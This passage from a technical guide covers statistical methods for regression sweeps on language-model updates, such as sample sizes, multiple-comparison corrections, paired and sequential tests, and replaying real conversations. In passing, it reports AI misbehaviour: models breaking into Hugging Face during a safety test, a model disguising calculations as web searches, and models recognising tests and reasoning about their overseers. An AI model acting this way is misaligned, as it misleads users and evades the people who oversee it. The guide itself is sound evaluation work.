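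It might also let them test before the company's own staff start using the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. The week before Axios published his comments, OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Anthropic's August Risk Report already describes a review before internal deployment. If developers accept Hobbhahn's argument, they will have to finish testing before internal use begins, not just before release. Far more checkpoints are used internally than are released, and a full re-evaluation of each costs $213,400 and takes four weeks, so most will get a sweep instead.

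## How many responses a sweep needs

The $50 sweep in the earlier budget consisted of 500 answers at ten cents each. At that price, a sweep large enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000 answers costs about $30,000. To choose a sweep size, a team has to know the smallest regression each size would detect. They can calculate this with short formulas, most of which long predate language models.

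### When no failures turn up

If a model gives a bad answer with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.6%, the chance of 500 good answers in a row is about 5%. A team that gets 500 good answers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.6%, though it may not be zero.

By the statistical rule of three, if *n* independent responses contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, used because 5% is one in 20.) Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 responses with no failures. An assistant with that failure rate would still fail ten times a day if it handled a million conversations a day. A single failure in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

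The limit applies only to the average failure rate across the sample's mix of prompts. A clean result is fairly reassuring about that average but is very weak evidence about any one behaviour. If the team spread its 500 prompts evenly over 50 categories, ten clean answers in one category would rule out only failure rates above 26% there.

### Detecting a rise

Most behaviours already go wrong occasionally before an update, so the team usually has to detect a rise in the failure rate. Suppose the reference model gives bad answers to 1% of prompts in some category, and the team wants to know whether an update has doubled this to 2%.

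Chance affects both measured rates. With *n* responses, a measured rate typically misses the true rate *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is its standard error. To get the standard error of the difference between two versions, square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. At the usual 5% level, testers raise an alarm when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because an unchanged model exceeds that only 5% of the time. But a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would trigger the alarm only half the time, since the measured value is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of an alarm (80% *power*), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for *n* gives

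*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 7.85 is 2.8 squared. A rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 responses from each version. Raising the power to 95% takes about 3,800. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula and works through a case in which detecting a three-point difference in benchmark scores takes 969 questions.

The difference is squared in the formula, so the cost of detecting a regression rises quickly as the regression gets smaller. The table below assumes 80% power and ten cents per response. Its last two columns also assume 40 categories and a stricter alarm level, for reasons explained in the next section.

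| Rise in bad answers | Responses per version, one category | Per category, corrected for 40 | Cost of 40 categories, per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 196 | 414 | $1,700 |
| 1% to 5% | 282 | 594 | $2,400 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,315 | 4,883 | $19,500 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,508 | about 49,600 | $198,000 |

The last row costs nearly as much as the $213,400 full re-evaluation budgeted earlier. A team can halve the total by reusing the reference model's saved answers, as long as the prompts, grader and serving software stay the same.

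A team can also use the formula to work out how small a rise its budget lets it detect. With $5,000, it can buy 50,000 responses, or 1,250 in each of 40 categories. At the stricter alarm level, this gives it an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 1% to about 3.4% in a given category, but only about a 12% chance of noticing a rise from 1% to 2%.

### Forty categories at once

If a team runs 40 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged model will trigger at least one false alarm 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Some of these alarms will be apparent improvements, but a team that counts only apparent regressions will still get a false alarm 64% of the time. Engineers who have to investigate false alarms after most updates will soon start ignoring them.

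The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each category then raises an alarm only at the 0.125% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole sweep below 5%. The stricter threshold also makes real regressions harder to detect, so the number of responses needed per category to catch a rise from 1% to 2% grows from 2,300 to 4,900.

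Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It ranks the tests by p-value, the chance that an unchanged model would show a difference at least that large. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/40, the next below 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first that is not below its threshold. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) used this method for a set of 40 comparisons.

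Controlling the *false discovery rate* is more lenient. It aims to ensure that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged categories are false alarms. The usual procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, also sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the last p-value that is below its rank times 0.05/40, then flags that category and every one before it. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0008, 0.002 and 0.003, and none of the others qualifies. Bonferroni and Holm flag only the first category. Benjamini–Hochberg flags all three, because 0.003 is below 3 × 0.05/40, or 0.00375.

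Controlling the false discovery rate saves more responses, compared with Bonferroni, when an update damages more categories. If the update doubles the failure rate in ten of the 40 categories, about 3,400 responses per category are enough to find most of the ten. If it damages only one category, the method is hardly better than Bonferroni. Controlling the false discovery rate is usually the more sensible choice for a sweep, because a flag leads to a closer look rather than a cancelled release.

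Retesting can reduce the number of responses further. The team flags categories at the ordinary 5% level, then tests only those again with fresh prompts and requires a significant change in the same direction. An unchanged category passes both stages with probability 0.05 × 0.025, or 0.125%, which equals the Bonferroni level. Each stage needs about 3,000 responses per category to keep 80% power over both stages. But only a few categories go to the second stage, so the total is about 130,000 responses per version instead of 195,000.

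### How much an unchanged model varies

All these formulas assume that the team knows how noisy its measurements are, which it can check by testing the same model twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this a null test and reports results for 40 combinations of small open models, fine-tunes and settings. Each combination answered 180 questions about self-interest twice, and the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference looked statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, as expected with a 5% false-alarm rate. Kaplan also found that the same model could differ by up to 3 points between server instances, so it is safer to run the old and new versions on the same instance.

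Scores on large benchmarks vary less between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, reports that almost 90% of results varied by less than one point across three runs of each benchmark. The noisiest benchmark had only 100 questions, and its scores had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points.

A model's overall score can stay stable while its results on individual tests change. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent whose overall quality score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. A team that ran each scenario once before an update and once after would probably see several apparent regressions that were only random variation between runs.

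Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, so it always picks its most likely next word, doesn't remove all the noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that rounding errors still depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server processes at the same time. They ran the same command twice on an unchanged Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and 1.3% of its 25,282 scores flipped between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or serving software, which in theory should make no difference, flipped up to 2.8%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because the team would then be testing a model that behaves differently from the one its customers use.

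### Running both versions on the same prompts

If the team tests each version of the model on a different random selection of prompts, one version may do worse simply because its prompts were harder. Using the same prompts for both removes this source of noise and lets the team compare the versions prompt by prompt.

The standard method is McNemar's test, from 1947, which uses only the flips, meaning the prompts on which one version's response was acceptable and the other's was not. Let *b* be the number of prompts on which only the reference model was acceptable, and *c* the number on which only the update was. If the update has made no difference overall, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Suppose a team runs 1,000 prompts, and the reference model fails 10 and the update fails 20. Five of the failures are on the same prompts, so *b* is 15 and *c* is 5.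 The chance of at least 15 heads in 20 tosses is 2.1%, so this result is reasonable evidence of a regression.

How many prompts pairing saves depends on how much the two versions' failures overlap. With the proportions in this example, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 1,560 prompts instead of 2,300. If the update adds new failures and fixes none of the old ones, 780 are enough. In the worst case, where the two versions fail on unrelated prompts, the team needs the same 2,300 as without pairing. For ordinary benchmarks, where a model might get half the questions right and flip between right and wrong on 10% of them, Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. Their paired test detected a drop of only 0.3 points in the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model after a change in how its working memory was stored.

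They also suggest combining categories. Adding up all the flips works best if an update has made everything slightly worse. If the damage may be confined to one category, the team can take the largest drop in any category and simulate how often coin tosses would produce a drop that large in at least one of the 40. Kaplan's preliminary run is a reason to do both. A harmful fine-tune left the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour statistically unchanged, while the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

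Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping prompts that are unlikely to flip, since only flips carry information. They ran the original model ten times with a little randomness and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved a large benchmark and kept about 86% of the flips caused by a heavily compressed version. The filter is good for testing compression but risky for a broad sweep. It would probably have removed the eight questions that exposed the insecure-code model, because the original GPT-4o never answered them badly.

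### The disagreement rate

A related statistic is simply the share of prompts on which two versions behave differently. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed AI systems, define it as

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the kind of outcome version *t* produces for it, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If 30 out of 1,000 requests get a different kind of outcome after an update, *D* is 3%.

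Abbas and colleagues present this as a way to find requests to inspect, and they don't measure typical rates. Kübler and colleagues applied the same idea to right and wrong answers by counting flips, which show why a high rate is not necessarily bad. Two compressed versions of the small Llama model disagreed with the original at nearly the same rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first was as accurate as the original and the second was clearly worse. An unchanged model can disagree with itself on 1.3% of prompts, so a team should first measure that figure for its own system.

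The statistic also misses any change within one kind of outcome. If both versions answer a question about a drug dose, *D* counts this as agreement, even if the old answer was right and the new one is dangerous. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the content of answers as well.

The disagreement rate is still worth calculating, because McNemar's test misses changes that cancel out in the failure rate. Suppose an update fixes 40 rude answers and introduces 40 wrong drug doses. The failure rate stays the same, so McNemar's test detects no change. But at least 80 prompts count as disagreements if the team treats acceptable and unacceptable answers as different outcomes, and someone who reads those answers will see the wrong doses.

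### Asking the same question ten times

Ten answers to each of 500 prompts give less information than one answer to each of 5,000 prompts, because a model that mishandles a prompt once will probably mishandle it again. A standard correction is to divide the number of responses by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0.3, the 5,000 responses from 500 prompts are equivalent to about 1,350 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures is 0.22% rather than 0.06%.

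Rewording a question doesn't make the answers independent either. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question, and the correlation between them multiplied the variance of his comparisons by up to three. Miller found the same problem in a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. The insecure-code experiment had only eight questions, so Kaplan counts eight independent observations, however many answers the researchers collected.

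Studies seem to disagree about whether repeats are worthwhile. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and concludes that unlimited repeats would narrow the typical model's confidence interval by at most 14%. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that repeats can help a great deal. On a 164-problem coding benchmark, two models normally have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

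The results are consistent because they measure different things. The first is about one model's score, where most of the uncertainty comes from which problems are in the benchmark, and repeating the problems doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Wang's figure is for the difference between two models on the same problems. Pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in individual answers, which averaging over repeats reduces.

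New prompts are still better than repeats if the team has them. In an example from Miller, asking each of 198 questions ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, asking 1,980 different questions once each would reduce it to about 4.2 points with the same number of responses. Repeats make sense when prompts are scarce, which is common for tasks that an expert has to write.

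### When the grader makes mistakes

So far the grader has been perfect. Suppose instead that it wrongly flags 1% of good answers and catches 90% of bad ones. If the true rate of bad answers is *θ*, the grader flags a share of

0.01 + (0.90 − 0.01) × *θ*

A grader that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of other answers will flag 1.089% of answers when the true rate is 0.1%, and about eleven of every twelve flags will be wrong. At a true rate of 0.2%, it will flag 1.178%. Detecting this difference of less than a tenth of a point takes about 222,000 responses per version, compared with 23,500 for a perfect grader. Grader errors matter much less for common behaviours. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 4,500 responses with the same grader and 2,300 with a perfect one.

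For rare behaviours, the cheapest remedy is often to have a person read every flagged answer. If the reader makes no mistakes, this removes the false flags, and the only remaining error is the 10% of real cases that were never flagged. The number of responses needed falls to about 26,000 per version, of which the person reads roughly 300. At ten cents a response, this saves almost $20,000 per version before paying the reader.

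When the behaviour is too common for that, a team can correct the grader with a small random sample that people have also labeled. *Prediction-powered inference* does this with a subtraction:

corrected rate = grader's rate on the large sample − grader's average overcount on the small sample

Suppose the grader flags 3% of 10,000 answers. In a labeled sample of 500, it flags 20 and people flag 12. The grader has overcounted by 8 in 500, or 1.6%, so subtracting that from 3% gives a corrected rate of 1.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller sample. If the grader made ten mistakes in the 500, nine false flags and one miss, the 95% margin is about 1.3 points either way. The 500 human labels alone would have given nearly the same margin. The method helps more with common behaviours. If 30% of answers are bad and the grader is wrong on 5%, the standard error falls from about 2 points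 with the human labels alone to 1.1 with the method.

The older approach estimates the grader's two error rates, then solves the equation above for *θ*. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for graders. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference gives narrower margins in large samples. Knowing the error rates is still useful for other purposes, such as choosing between graders. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to set a cut-off for certifying that failures are below a stated limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the labeled sample contains 50 bad answers and 450 good ones, with the error rates given above. By the paper's formula, the team can certify the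 model if the grader flags fewer than about 4.6% of 10,000 answers. If the team knew the error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 5.1%.

All of these corrections need enough labeled examples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not report corrected figures with fewer than 15 human labels. If a bad behaviour occurs once in 1,000 answers, labeling 1,000 random answers will turn up only about one example, which is too few to estimate how many the grader misses. The team has to get bad examples somewhere else, for instance from a model it has deliberately made worse.

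Kaplan argues that grader errors mostly cancel in comparisons between versions, because a grader applied in the same way to both makes the same errors on both. In his experiments the grader contributed only 2 to 16% of the noise, so asking more questions would have helped more than improving the grader. This is right for the behaviours he measured, where even the best-behaved models gave an undesired answer at least 2% of the time, but it is less reassuring for rare behaviours. An update that makes answers longer could raise the grader's false-flag rate from 1% to 1.1%, which would look the same as bad answers doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. A team that tests for rare behaviours should therefore have people label some answers from both versions.

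### Stopping early

Checking results as they come in lets a team stop after 200 terrible answers instead of paying for the other 2,100, but stopping at the first significant difference causes too many false alarms. With five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, an unchanged model triggers an alarm about 14% of the time.

*Sequential tests* account in advance for repeated checks of the results. The classic one, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, keeps a running score. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method for AI agents, gives an example in which a healthy agent passes 90% of trials and a regressed one 80%. Each pass adds ln(0.8/0.9), or about −0.12, to the score, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. The tester stops and accepts the agent if the score falls to −2.25, or stops and rejects it if the score rises to 2.89. These limits keep the chance of rejecting a healthy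 agent to about 5% and the chance of accepting a regressed one to about 10%. The test would reject an agent that failed its first five trials and accept one that passed its first 20.

AgentAssay calculates that a fixed-size test would need about 109 trials. A sequential test needs about 52 on average if the agent is healthy. For a regressed agent, AgentAssay gives 34, but Wald's standard approximation gives about 54, so a team should plan on saving about half the trials in either case.

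A newer family of tests measures evidence as winnings from a bet. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. For paired prompts, the tester could multiply the money by 1.5 for each flip against the update and by 0.5 for each flip in its favour. If flips are equally likely to go either way, the average multiplier is 1, so the tester can't expect to profit. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, however often the tester looks. Eight flips in a row against the update would be enough to reach $20.

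In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind in which a small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet on the next one. They removed the safety training from three open models and compared toxicity before and after. For the Llama model, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples and needed fewer samples for the more heavily altered ones. False alarms stayed below 5%. The test also has a tolerance setting, so a team can ignore changes too small to matter.

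A betting test can stop early only when something is wrong. If the update is harmless, the money never reaches $20, and the team keeps collecting responses until it reaches its own limit. Wald's test can also stop early with a pass, so it will often need fewer responses, since most updates are probably harmless in most categories.

### Showing that little has changed

Suppose a team collects 100 answers from each version and finds two bad ones before the update and four after. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 6.7, so the team can't rule out that the update quadrupled the failure rate. A small enough sample can't show a significant difference, so a rule that passes any update with no significant regression favours teams that test less.

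An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. Before testing, the team states the largest change it would accept, called the margin, and the update passes only if the data rule out anything larger. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) does this with two one-sided tests, one for each direction, which is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies inside the margin. A sweep usually needs only the test for a decline, called a non-inferiority test, because an improvement of any size is acceptable.

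The number of responses a sweep needs depends on the margin, which is the rise in bad answers that the test must rule out. If bad answers occur 1% of the time and the update changes nothing, showing with 80% power that the rate has risen by less than one point takes about 1,200 responses per version. A margin of half a point takes about 4,900, and a tenth of a point takes about 122,000. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing the margin on a real requirement, such as a service agreement, rather than choosing a round number. Rises small enough to seem harmless can also add up over many updates.

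Testing 40 categories makes a harmless update more likely to fail at least one test. If each test has 80% power, a harmless update has only about a 0.01% chance of passing all 40 (0.8⁴⁰). Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,500 responses per category for the one-point margin. The extra categories don't make a bad update more likely to pass, because it still has to pass in the category it damaged.

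The team should set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could find a possible rise of 4 points and then decide that 5 would have been acceptable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a margin worked out from the results only rules out effects larger than that margin and doesn't show that the versions are equivalent.

Even a proper equivalence result holds only for the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its score for self-interest was within 3 points of a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A company that tests with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money is selling a configuration it hasn't tested.

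## Sampling across behaviour categories and real conversations

A team can use the sample-size formulas to work out how many responses it needs from one category of behaviour. It still has to choose the categories, divide a limited budget among them, and find prompts that resemble the ones users will send.

### Drawing up the strata

A *stratum* is one of the behaviour categories a team sorts its test prompts into before sampling. Every prompt has to belong to exactly one stratum, and the team has to know which one before any model answers. For example, a team can use "conversations in which the model can search the web" as a stratum, but not "answers that misreport a search result", because it can't sort prompts that way until it has the answers. The grader can count misreporting within each stratum instead.

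The usual categories to sample across are the type of harm a prompt could lead to, the user's task, the language, whether the model has tools, and the length of the conversation. An update can cause a regression along any of these. It might weaken refusals in Thai but not in English, or produce a model that declines a request in the first message but complies after the thirtieth. But a team can't sample every combination well. Ten harm types, eight tasks, six languages, tools or no tools, and three lengths make 2,880 combinations, so a sweep of 10,000 responses would average fewer than four per combination.

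It is more practical to stratify on the one or two properties that affect failure rates most and label each prompt with the others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. The company draws one sample a day and reuses it for separate estimates by country, part of the app and age of the content. Similarly, a sweep that happens to include 600 Spanish prompts yields an estimate for Spanish, though the design doesn't guarantee that number.

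Stratifying also keeps one source from dominating a sweep when the pool of prompts is uneven. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) sampled 100 sessions from a pool of 716 recorded coding sessions. It drew from different software projects in turn, because about 30 of 100 randomly chosen sessions would have come from a single project.

### Dividing the budget

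Let *W*ₕ be a stratum's share of traffic, *n*ₕ the number of responses sampled from it, and *p̂*ₕ the share of those responses that are bad. The estimated failure rate across all traffic is the sum of the strata's rates, weighted by their shares:

*p̂* = Σ *W*ₕ *p̂*ₕ

The variance of this estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

Var(*p̂*) = Σ *W*ₕ² *S*ₕ² / *n*ₕ

where *S*ₕ² is *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ), the variance of a single response in that stratum.

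Suppose everyday chat makes up 90% of an assistant's traffic and fails 0.1% of the time. Health and emotional topics make up 9% and fail 1% of the time, and agentic tasks make up 1% and fail 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.28%, and each of these three strata contributes about a third of it. *Proportional allocation* splits a sample of 10,000 responses by share of traffic, into 9,000, 900 and 100. The standard error of the estimated overall rate is 0.052 percentage points, hardly better than the 0.053 from simple random sampling.

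The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a better division in 1934. *Neyman allocation* gives each stratum a number of responses proportional to its share times its standard deviation:

*n*ₕ = *n* × *W*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼ

In the example, this gives about 7,040 chat responses, 2,220 health responses and 740 agentic ones. The variance falls by about 39%, and the standard error drops to 0.040 points. Each extra chat response adds little information because most are fine, whereas the outcome of an agentic task is much harder to predict.

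The gains on real benchmarks tend to be smaller. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped a knowledge benchmark's questions by how uncertain a small model was about them. Equal and proportional allocation each cut the mean squared error by about 9% compared with uniform sampling, and an approximate version of Neyman's rule cut it by about 16%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used automatic scores to decide which strata should get more human labels. On one dataset, this cut the error by 3% or 7%, depending on the model that supplied the scores, but the approach can also make estimates worse.

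Neyman's basic formula treats every response as equally expensive, which is badly wrong for a sweep that includes agentic tasks. One more response in a stratum lowers the variance by about *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ². The best division is the one in which the last dollar buys the same reduction everywhere, so if a response costs *c*ₕ,

*n*ₕ ∝ *W*ₕ*S*ₕ / √*c*ₕ

At the earlier prices of ten cents for a short answer and $1.84 for an agentic run, the Neyman allocation costs about $2,290, nearly twice as much as the proportional one, because it includes 640 more agentic runs. With the same $2,290, the team could have bought 19,500 responses through proportional sampling and got a lower variance than with the Neyman allocation. When the formula includes costs, the same money buys about 12,900 chat responses, 4,100 health responses and 320 agentic runs, and the variance is about 20% lower than with proportional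 sampling at that price.

A team has to estimate the standard deviations from the reference model's results or from a small pilot. A pilot can mislead when failures are rare. If 0.1% of chat responses fail, a pilot of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign the stratum no further responses. To avoid fixing the allocation on one early estimate, *TS-Neyman* (2026) repeatedly draws plausible values for the standard deviations, given the results so far, and samples as if those values were true.

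A shift in traffic can also change the overall failure rate even when the model stays the same. If agentic tasks grew from 1% to 5% of traffic at the expense of chat, the rate would rise from 0.28% to 0.68%. A team should therefore apply the same traffic weights to the reference model and the update.

### Protecting the worst category

Neyman allocation minimises the error in the overall failure rate, but that rate can change little even when one category gets much worse. Suppose an update raises the failure rate on agentic tasks from 10% to 20%. The overall rate rises only from 0.28% to 0.38%, which is about 1.7 standard errors under the Neyman allocation and below the usual alarm threshold of 1.96. The failure rates for the 740 agentic responses alone differ by more than five standard errors.

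A team that worries about its worst category should set a minimum number of responses for every category. The table compares four ways of dividing 10,000 responses per version among the categories. The last column gives the smallest rise in agentic failures that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, without a correction for testing several categories.

| Allocation | Chat | Health | Agentic | Standard error of overall rate | Detectable agentic rise |
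|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.052 points | 10% to 25% |
| Neyman | 7,040 | 2,220 | 740 | 0.040 points | 10% to 15% |
| At least 2,500 each | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.044 points | 10% to 12.5% |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.052 points | 10% to 12.2% |

Compared with Neyman allocation, a minimum of 2,500 raises the variance of the overall estimate by 21%, and equal allocation raises it by 65%. In this example the minimum looks statistically worthwhile, since it roughly halves the smallest agentic rise the sweep can detect and still gives a more precise overall estimate than proportional sampling. However, 2,500 agentic runs cost $4,600, twice as much as the whole Neyman sweep.

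There is a second reason for a minimum. For their share of traffic, strata where the reference model rarely fails get the fewest responses under Neyman's rule, but a regression can start from zero, as it did in the insecure-code experiment. (A team can also weight strata by how much harm a failure would do, which matters most for catastrophic risks.)

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) show in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* that minimising variance can also backfire when people check a grader's verdicts one at a time and stop once the evidence is clear. In their setting, the grader is a language model that has already compared both versions on every prompt, and the team must choose which comparisons a person should check. Neyman allocation, which minimises variance, rarely picks comparisons the grader is confident about. If the grader is 99% sure that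 only the new version answered correctly, a person checks that prompt about a sixth as often as one on which the grader is undecided.

But a confident grader can still be wrong, and the result is then about as far from its prediction as possible. In the betting tests described earlier, the tester has to keep every bet small enough not to lose everything on one such error. The less often a person checks a prompt, the more an error there counts, so the bets have to be smaller and the evidence accumulates slowly. Neyman allocation needed more human labels even as the grader's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues instead check each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far its result could fall below the prediction. Their method needed fewer labels than every alternative they tried.

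### Replaying real conversations

A company with many users can avoid most of these choices by sampling its own traffic at random. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-step method for doing this, called Deployment Simulation.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
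2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the replies with an automated auditing system for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each one, and measure how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

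The researchers tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the output of tools. The random sample came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers, coding agents, developers using the programming interface, and any conversation with an attached file. It therefore gave fair coverage only of consumer chat.

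The researchers compared Deployment Simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused failures in the past and covered nine categories of disallowed content. Across three releases, 13 of the rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted seven. Three of the six misses were for extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures from any version and so could not show a change. Any test set that every version passes can have a similar problem.

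The other simple forecast, that nothing would change, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories but was no more accurate overall, because most rates had barely moved and last month's figures were a good guide. It came closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. The eight matter more to someone looking for regressions, because a team can't find a regression by assuming no change.

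OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied an 85% drop, but the rate roughly tripled.

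To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay. The replay caused most of the large errors, and with a perfect replay the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software generated replies slightly differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

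Errors of this kind matter less if a team replays *both* versions. The simulation put harassment at 37.6 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's real one would have made it look like a large improvement. Comparing the two simulated rates shows little change, which is roughly right. Both versions should also get the same conversations, because in OpenAI's data the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to system prompts during the same period may account for some of this.

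Agentic work is harder to replay because each step depends on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems would defeat the purpose of testing it first. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools, working from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. Without these aids, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

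Outsiders and small companies have no such archive, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The forecasts identified which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is a weak signal, but a team with no logs can get it for little more than the cost of the replies, which is $10,000 per version for 100,000 replies at ten cents each.

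### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Replayed conversations also largely avoid a weakness of conventional tests, which is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than it would with real users. The ability to recognise a test is called *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about the people or systems overseeing the model.

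The table compares real and replayed conversations with two kinds of alignment test. Scheming tests check for covert misbehaviour such as sabotage, and reward-hacking tests check whether a model cheats to get a good score.

| Measure | Real | Replayed | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
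| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Ordinary capability tests were just as easy to spot. The model classified every sample from SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, as a test. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

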